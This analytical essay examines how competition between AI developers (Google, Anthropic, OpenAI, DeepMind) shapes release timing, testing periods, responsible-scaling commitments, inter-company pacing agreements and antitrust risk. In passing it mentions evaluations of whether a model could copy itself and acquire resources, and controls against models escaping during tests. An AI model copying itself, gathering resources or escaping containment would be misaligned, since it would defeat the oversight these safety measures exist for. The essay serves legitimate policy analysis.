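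At a company meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". Google worried that its system, LaMDA, would give answers that sounded right but were wrong.

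ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" inside Google. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that by March, Pichai was facing questions from his staff about the product.

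Pichai still defends the original decision, saying in Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) that Google waited because LaMDA was not reliable enough. That may be true of 2021 and 2022. But the error in the advertisement was the kind of mistake Google had said it was worried about, so it is hard to believe that better reliability explains the timing of Bard. By then, the competitive risk of waiting had changed much more than the technology had.

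Anthropic made the opposite choice with less money. In the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, it finished training the first version of Claude. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei knew a release could make the company rich and famous, but decided to keep testing it internally. Amodei said in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company waited because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was and didn't want to start a race.

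About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. This removed Anthropic's second reason for waiting but not its first, and the company didn't release Claude until March 2023, after a total delay that Amodei puts at roughly six months. Unlike Google, Anthropic kept its margin for more than three months after a rival's release, though it may also have needed some of that time to build a product.

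Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It postponed the race by only about three months, so the public benefited less than Anthropic had hoped. In February 2026, Amodei told an interviewer that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were, NDTV reported. If so, the unilateralist's curse applied, and the restraint could last only until one of those companies decided to release. Amodei has said of Anthropic's decision, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but admits that it isn't clear-cut.

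OpenAI was also worried about starting a race. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would push competitors to move faster and lower their safety standards. This was one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. It also asked forecasters what would reduce the danger. One of their answers was to wait another six months, but OpenAI launched without the extra delay.

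By then a longer wait might not have achieved much, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the middle of those six months and Google and others were already racing to respond. A company that holds back its most powerful model to avoid provoking rivals can still provoke them with a weaker one that is easier to use. The forecasters' exercise is still worth copying, because neither of the two-company games above includes the effect of a launch on how careful everyone else is.

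### Shorter tests and later documents

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times investigation which reported that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety tests but, two years after GPT-4, allowed days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, and quotes one who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

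Published records give some support to the testers. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| OpenAI model | Launch | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | OpenAI's own safety work |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months | Period of outside testing before launch, inferred from dates |
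| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days | METR's access |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | METR's access to an earlier version |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3 days | Apollo's access |

The rows measure different things, so the six-month and three-day figures are not directly comparable. The first row covers OpenAI's own work, and the last three each cover one outside group, whose work may have been only a small part of the testing. The table does show that some outside testers already had less than a week in September 2024, before the newspaper reports.

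More time doesn't guarantee a better test. During the six months of safety work before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The Center could not retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had the version that OpenAI released.

A company can have good reasons for testing faster. It can automate tests that people used to run by hand, and a small update to a familiar model needs less study than a new design. But models now work on much longer tasks than GPT-4 could, and testing them on such tasks takes time because testers have to run each task repeatedly and read the results. A few days of testing would probably have been more adequate in 2023 than it is now.

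Release dates are weaker evidence of pressure. Qi notes that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models between 12 and 24 November 2025. The companies may have been reacting to one another or following similar development schedules, and the dates alone don't show that any of them cut a test short.

Safety documents have also arrived late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. Earlier that year, OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, weeks after launching the tool. A company that publishes late may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't check the results until customers are already using the model, and a serious objection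 would be most useful before then.

Developers sometimes publish no safety document at all. At the end of 2025, only four of 30 leading AI agents had one of their own. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that even a state-of-the-art model was released without published safety evaluations. Its two writers were embarrassed at how long they had taken to notice, and they urged more people outside the laboratories to read system cards within days of a release. If specialists can miss such an omission, a company under competitive pressure may expect few consequences for it.

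### Telling erosion from a change of mind

A developer may shorten its tests or end a restriction because the danger proved smaller than it feared or its safeguards improved. It may also do so because of competition, which is a worse reason and one that companies rarely admit, so outsiders have to judge by what they can see.

New evidence about safety is the best sign that a developer has really changed its mind about whether a model is ready. Anthropic published test results for its safeguards when it released Fable 5. Google offered much less evidence to explain why its chatbot was ready in February 2023 but not in December 2022. OpenAI could best answer complaints about its shorter tests by showing that they find as many faults as the longer ones did.

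When a standard changes just after a rival's launch, competition is a likely cause, but the launch may also have closed the protected window, the period in which waiting prevents harm, and that is a good reason to release. This reason applies only to harms that the rival's product can also cause. ChatGPT's launch, for example, did not make LaMDA's answers any more accurate. A company that relaxes a restriction after a rival ships, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, should therefore be able to name the harm that waiting no longer prevents.

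It also matters whether a company announces a change, because a company that expects to explain itself has a reason to think harder first. In April 2025, within days of the reports about testing, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework that no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Critics could read the new rules and argue with them, whereas the public learned about the shorter tests only because people talked to a newspaper. In 2026, Anthropic was also open about dropping a promise to pause, but announcing a change doesn't make it wise.

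Outsiders can't apply any of this to an unwritten standard. Some people who knew Anthropic in 2022 understood that it would release only models weaker than the best on the market, while others close to the company had never heard of such a policy. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. It is now almost impossible to tell whether Anthropic broke a promise, changed its mind or did neither.

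I would call Bard a clear case of erosion, because Google made the change after a rival's launch, with little new evidence and without resolving its stated worry. OpenAI's shorter tests are probably another, but the case is weaker because better methods may explain some of the time saved.

### When caution pays

Developers sometimes hold back despite competition, in ways the simple game doesn't predict. In 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for 40 days after GPT-5.5 had matched it in AISI's first comparison, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra while its competitors were still selling theirs.

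One explanation is that customers may prefer a careful supplier. Suppose that in the first game, customers worth b move from the company that ships early to the one that waits. Shipping is worth 14 more than waiting, so waiting becomes the better choice once b exceeds 14, or about one-seventh of the market. Banks and hospitals might switch because an accident with a supplier's model could cause problems for them too.

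Clark, who co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world and reported that by August 2026 it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. This shows that a company can hold back a model early on and still succeed, but not that caution caused the success, because customers may have chosen Claude mainly for the quality of its work.

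A late start also seems to do less lasting damage than the game assumes. Google initially fell behind ChatGPT, but three years later its Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and this time OpenAI declared a "code red", as Qi recounts. If the slower company catches up after a quarter of a product's life, the advantage of shipping alone falls from 20 to 5. That is less than the loss of 6 from the extra accident risk, so both companies would do better to wait.

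Google and Anthropic are not typical, though. Google could fund years of catching up from its advertising profits, and Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by mid-2024. A start-up that waited six months and ran out of money would be missing from the record, so looking only at surviving companies probably understates the risk of caution.

Careful companies can also change what their rivals do. Amodei told CFR that within months of Anthropic publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, other companies published similar policies. He calls this a "race to the top". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo that such voluntary policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Both can be right, since rivals may copy a policy when it requires little of them and abandon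 it when it begins to delay their products.

Customers can reward careful companies only if they can identify them. Outside comparisons help. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, examines how open and checkable the documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. A company that wants credit for its caution therefore has a commercial reason to publish its system cards on time and to give outside testers more than a few days.

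## Writing commitments that take rivals into account

A company can promise how careful it will be before competitive pressure arrives. A *unilateral commitment* holds whatever competitors do, while a *competitor-contingent commitment* applies only if rivals behave in a stated way. A company can also set a *public goal* by announcing what it will do and by when. The goal isn't binding, but people can see whether the company meets it.

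A conditional promise can do more to restrain a rival than an unconditional one. In the two-company game, if one company promises to wait no matter what, its rival earns 62 by shipping and only 48 by waiting. If the company promises to wait only as long as the rival does, the rival earns 48 if both wait and 42 if both ship, so it waits. This works only if the rival believes the promise and each company can see what the other is doing.

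Anthropic has tried all three kinds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, began in 2023 as an unconditional promise. Since February 2026 it has consisted mostly of plans and public goals, with a few conditional promises in an appendix.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment". When a model crossed a capability threshold, the company needed matching safeguards or had to stop.

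The promise had some effect. To keep it, Anthropic built better filters for dangerous questions about chemistry and biology, and in May 2025 it activated the required safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the models were safe, but the tests were too crude to show that the models were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the matter either, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but the US government had done little. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the requirements for the most capable models, citing a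 RAND report that called the highest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, the company plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. For the industry, it recommends a much more demanding standard, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that not even a team backed by a leading government could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

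Anthropic turns its own plans into public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty combined. The company reported meeting the goal on 6 October. The goal had a deadline and a standard for success, though Anthropic chose both and judged the result itself. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious security research projects. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes that it had done so by 2 April, which is little evidence of whether its security had improved. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

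Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds of marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must approve it too. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. These extra requirements are a sensible precaution, because a company can easily use its competitors' behavior to excuse its own.

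Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also require a public or private review. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. When the review is public, the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

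Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
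| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the automated-research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a report; guarantees the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

### The three competitor scenarios

The three conditional promises are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Two depend on the term "highly capable", which means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

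A company crosses that threshold if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

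| Scenario | What triggers it | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
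| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the first promise, Anthropic commits to using its lead for safety. How often this applies depends on what "soon" means, which the appendix doesn't define. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "soon" means within six months, Anthropic will almost never be far enough ahead for the promise to apply, but if it means within six weeks, the promise could apply fairly often.

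The second promise fails if even one relevant competitor is careless or secretive. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models and each has an 80% chance of being able to demonstrate strong safety. If those chances are independent, there is only a 33% chance that all five can.

The third promise is the easiest to trigger, since it takes only one competitor with one better safeguard. For example, if OpenAI's monitoring of Astra proved clearly better than Anthropic's and no more expensive to copy, Anthropic would have to try to match it, but could keep releasing models in the meantime.

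The first two promises leave a large gap between them. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay. The company considers roughly this situation likely enough to prepare for. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix doesn't require it, but this is a statement of intent that leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

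The appendix does not specify who decides whether a scenario applies. Under the policy's general rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the text, and he and the chief executive make the final decision on development and release plans after a risk report. They must tell the board and the trust their decision. The policy does not require Anthropic to announce when a scenario begins or ends, and outside reviewers assess the risk report, not the triggers.

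### A threshold met in a securities filing

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met the automated-research threshold, and it disclosed this on 10 November in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amendment, which bases the conclusion on the pace of Anthropic's research and the models it expects to build, not on the performance of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

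The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But they make the appendix hard to apply, because the appendix refers to a highly capable model that Anthropic has or will imminently have, while the new finding rests on unnamed future models that might be some way off. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. An outsider reading the filing could not tell whether the company thought it had met half of the first trigger.

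The measurement was very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective scale by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 for a factor of two. No method of measuring AI progress is precise enough to separate those numbers reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

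The policy lets Anthropic act on a forecast, which is wise when the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and METR has said that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models.

### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 has three premises. The total risk from AI depends on many developers. If one of them pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. And the company that pauses will lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

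The first premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is then 9.6%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 0.5%, the total falls to 8.2%. Its cut of 1.5 percentage points lowers the total by about 1.4 points, even though the other four have done nothing.

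One company's caution loses its value only when the same harm would happen through a rival's model. Many kinds of misuse meet that condition, but rivals' carelessness is no reason for Anthropic to relax its controls against a Claude model breaking into somebody's network.

Whether careless developers set the pace depends on who pauses and for how long. A company three months ahead of its rivals will still lead after a six-week pause, but a company level with them will fall behind if it stops for a year. Rivals might also pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, though each was responding to incidents of its own. The risk of letting careless developers set the pace is therefore a good argument against promising an indefinite pause, but a weak one against promising a short pause. Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

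Amodei's own conduct supports this distinction. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in general releases of new advanced models.

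A month earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus and concluded that the company would not slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would act only if the rest of the industry did. Anthropic went further than this close reader of its documents expected, which is to its credit, but a rival deciding whether to wait could not have counted on Anthropic to do so.

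The third premise, about influence, is the hardest to test. Anthropic thinks it can pull other companies towards better practices. Amodei (2026) gives hiring as an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies soon take more interest in the same practices. He thinks the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but admits that other companies have some too, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

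Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from this admission that a company that can lead on safety from second place doesn't have to be first on capability, and that racing for both encourages others to do the same. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. His argument about second place is probably right for short delays, because a company doesn't lose its reputation or its researchers in six weeks. A company that fell years behind would lose access to the most capable models, and perhaps the money to study them. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to believe that it must stay in front, so this premise needs more evidence than the other two, and the company has offered less.

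### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics objected to the change, and they also felt that Anthropic and its staff had let people believe the earlier policy was binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version by someone involved with it, largely concedes this second point. It says people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but adds that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

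If so, the 2023 promise was never fully unconditional. It constrained Anthropic because changing it in public would be embarrassing, and Anthropic did face that embarrassment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as a dropped pledge and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But employees, customers and legislators may have relied on the bolder description before the change, and pointing to a warning deep in a policy document doesn't fully address their complaint.

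The timing also looked bad, because Anthropic loosened its rules as they were about to become more demanding. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have brought further duties under the old policy.

Anthropic replies that it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, when it could have quietly defined the missing safeguards to be easy to meet. Doing so would have been worse. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the first version's unilateral commitments were meant to lead to a treaty or legislation, which "hasn't materialized as of yet". This is a fair reason to reconsider, but it would have been more convincing if the 2023 policy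 had set a date for reviewing the promise if no law had followed.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. It favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. It describes the roadmap and risk reports as valuable, but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

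The critics have the stronger argument about communication, and the defenders are right that a promise that is impossible to keep protects nobody. Anthropic could have accepted both points without dropping the whole promise. It could have kept an unconditional duty to pause for a limited time, say up to two months, whenever its safeguards fell short, and made only longer pauses depend on competitors. Judging by its later behaviour, the company could accept a delay of about that length.

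### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers took rivals into account before Anthropic did. andreisavine argues in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that every other major laboratory had accepted "exactly this logic" by February 2026. The logic was similar, but the wording of the commitments differs in important ways.

OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these terms may have changed.

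The most important difference from Appendix A is the default when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it can show that a competitor has been careless, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has clear evidence that it is far ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Companies usually know little about one another's unreleased models and internal safeguards, so in most cases OpenAI would still be bound by its requirements while Anthropic would have no duty to delay.

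OpenAI's clause has weaknesses too. OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and a standard defined as better than a rival's can fall when the rival's does. If a competitor's protection falls from 50 to 40 on a 100-point scale, a company that only has to do better can lower its own from 55 to 45 and still keep its word.

Google DeepMind's wording, from February 2025, is looser than either. Google recommends some protections for the industry as a whole, because they do society much less good if only one company adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't promise to act once others do, or say how many others would be enough, so andreisavine goes too far in reading this as making any pause conditional on the whole industry. Google could follow every protection or drop several without clearly breaking its word.

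### Making a conditional promise checkable

Suppose a developer wants to promise four weeks of outside testing before it releases any model above its danger threshold, but doesn't want to be bound by that promise if a careless rival releases first. The developer can write an exception that outsiders can check.

The exception needs a trigger that people outside the company can observe. "A competitor will soon have a similar model" is too vague, because it depends on a forecast and on the meaning of "soon". The developer could name a test and apply the exception only once a rival has publicly sold a model that scores at least as well on it and whose safeguards outside testers have broken. This trigger would miss some dangerous situations, but outsiders could tell whether it had been met.

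A commitment should also say what evidence counts and what happens when that evidence is missing. OpenAI's approach is better here because the company must keep its safeguards until it can prove that it may relax them. When a trigger depends on a number, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does, the developer should decide in advance how to treat borderline results. If a threshold of two is meant to give early warning, a factor of 1.97 should count as reaching it.

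The developer then has to give notice. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. Two weeks' notice would give employees, customers and outside experts time to object while the company could still change its mind. A long notice period would defeat the purpose of the exception when a rival's release has already closed the protected window, but two weeks is short compared with most delays companies have chosen for themselves. The announcement should also appear where people who follow the company's safety policy will see it, and few of them read amendments to its prospectus.

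A developer should keep some protections whatever its rivals do, and define them in absolute terms so that rivals' choices can't weaken them. The example of the five developers suggests including controls that keep a model from escaping during tests, and tests for faults in the developer's own model, because both prevent harm regardless of what anybody else sells. The developer can more reasonably relax a filter against requests that another public model already answers. In the example, it might cut the outside testing from four weeks to two, but never skip it.

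Finally, somebody outside the company has to judge whether the conditions hold. METR has shown that such a judge can disagree with the company in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. In the later review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether they affected its findings. A developer should offer its judge at least those terms, and ask it to assess the trigger as well as the risk.

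When a company's promise depends on what its competitors are doing, a judge who sees only that company still can't establish whether the condition is met. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several organisations much the same access as its own risk staff, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. If the same evaluators also worked inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they could tell each company whether the others were keeping to a shared standard without revealing how the others' models work.

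## Getting rivals and governments to hold the same line

One developer's safety margin can become a shared standard if rivals copy it, companies agree on it, or a government requires it. People tried all three in 2026, but the United States still has no common minimum standard for releasing a model.

### What rivals copy

Amodei thinks a careful company can start a race to the top, because customers and recruits come to expect its precautions from rivals too. His main example is the safety framework. OpenAI published its first one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own, and ten more companies had one by the end of 2025.

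The timing is consistent with rivals following Anthropic's example, but governments were also pushing for frameworks of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and many of the later frameworks may owe more to that promise than to Anthropic. Rivals were also slower to copy Anthropic's more demanding promise to stop regardless of what others did. Anthropic eventually adopted the looser rule that OpenAI and Google already had, which takes competitors into account.

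OpenAI and Google both had some version of vetted access to hacking tools within five months of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI would probably have vetted some users without Anthropic's example. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI and therefore a weak source, reports that the access tiers OpenAI announced in May built on a programme from February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. It also reports that Altman had just dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI didn't copy Anthropic's most costly step, keeping the whole model from the public.

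In the fastest case of imitation, Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This is real influence, but a promise to admit evaluators requires little of a company until they find something that should delay a launch.

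Rivals seem to copy a precaution when it is easy to adopt or when customers ask for it, but rarely when it would mean giving up a head start. Imitation therefore spreads documents and testing methods better than it spreads delays. When attackers can get an ability from any one company, a precaution works only if every company adopts it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### Asking for the means to slow down

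On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

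Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists who signed. A count on the first day found 546 people from Anthropic, about 10% of its staff going by LinkedIn, along with 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google DeepMind (2%). Senior staff were well represented. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

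Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the statement too soft. He complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of tests, while the signatories might mean machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures would help much once AI systems were improving themselves. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it because it let people with different fears sign the same request.

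That is a fair defence of a vague petition, but an agreement would have to specify what each company must slow down and when. The statement is weak evidence of what its signatories would accept, since it required nothing of their employers. It does put on record that senior people at four competing companies think competition is limiting their caution.

Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California then put the request to the companies instead of the government. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers on 3 September to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and let third parties verify it. The legislators said this would not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

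Nine days later, Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. None had yet said which model would be delayed, for how long, or who would check.

### Catching a company that cheats

Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but rivals can't easily see whether it finished its tests, how large a model it is training, or how much of its research it has delegated to AI.

Suppose the two companies from the earlier game agree to finish testing before each of their next ten releases. Each earns 48 per release while both keep the pact. A company that secretly skips tests earns 62 per release until its rival finds out, after which both skip them and earn 42. Cheating earns more over the ten releases if it stays hidden for more than three. With a release every three months, inspectors would have about nine months to catch it. They would need access to test records, since a company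 that launches early may simply have learned to test faster.

A pact on the speed of development would be harder to check. A company could train a model in a data centre that its rivals don't know about, or get more from the same chips through a better method that leaves no outward sign. AI companies also have no agreed unit of progress for inspectors to count, as they count missiles under the nuclear arms deals that some of the experts Nolan consulted suggest as a model. METR and Anthropic had trouble deciding whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, even with the company's own figures.

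Independent evaluators working inside each company could solve part of this problem. They would be most useful for checking narrow promises, such as a minimum testing period or a ban on running a model outside an isolated system, because a breach would leave records. Companies that refuse to admit evaluators would remain a problem, and Chinese developers have few reasons to accept evaluators chosen by their American competitors.

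### When safety talks look like collusion

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay product releases could be one.

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of such subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claims that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay and the replies to it, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. They object only to what they call the "shortcut" of slowing down together, not to a company slowing down by itself.

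The case looks weak on the facts. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Agreeing with an essay does not amount to agreeing to delay a product, and Anthropic has since released new models. The July statement is an especially poor basis for a claim because US courts generally protect competitors that lobby the government together.

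An actual agreement to delay releases would be at greater risk under antitrust law, even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not reopen the question.

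Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

Companies can share test methods and incident reports and define common terms while each still decides when to release. Anthropic, for example, is developing a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. This work doesn't restrict anyone's sales, so it can probably go ahead now. An agreement on the pace of development or the date of a launch limits what customers can buy, so a cautious company would want legal protection before making one.

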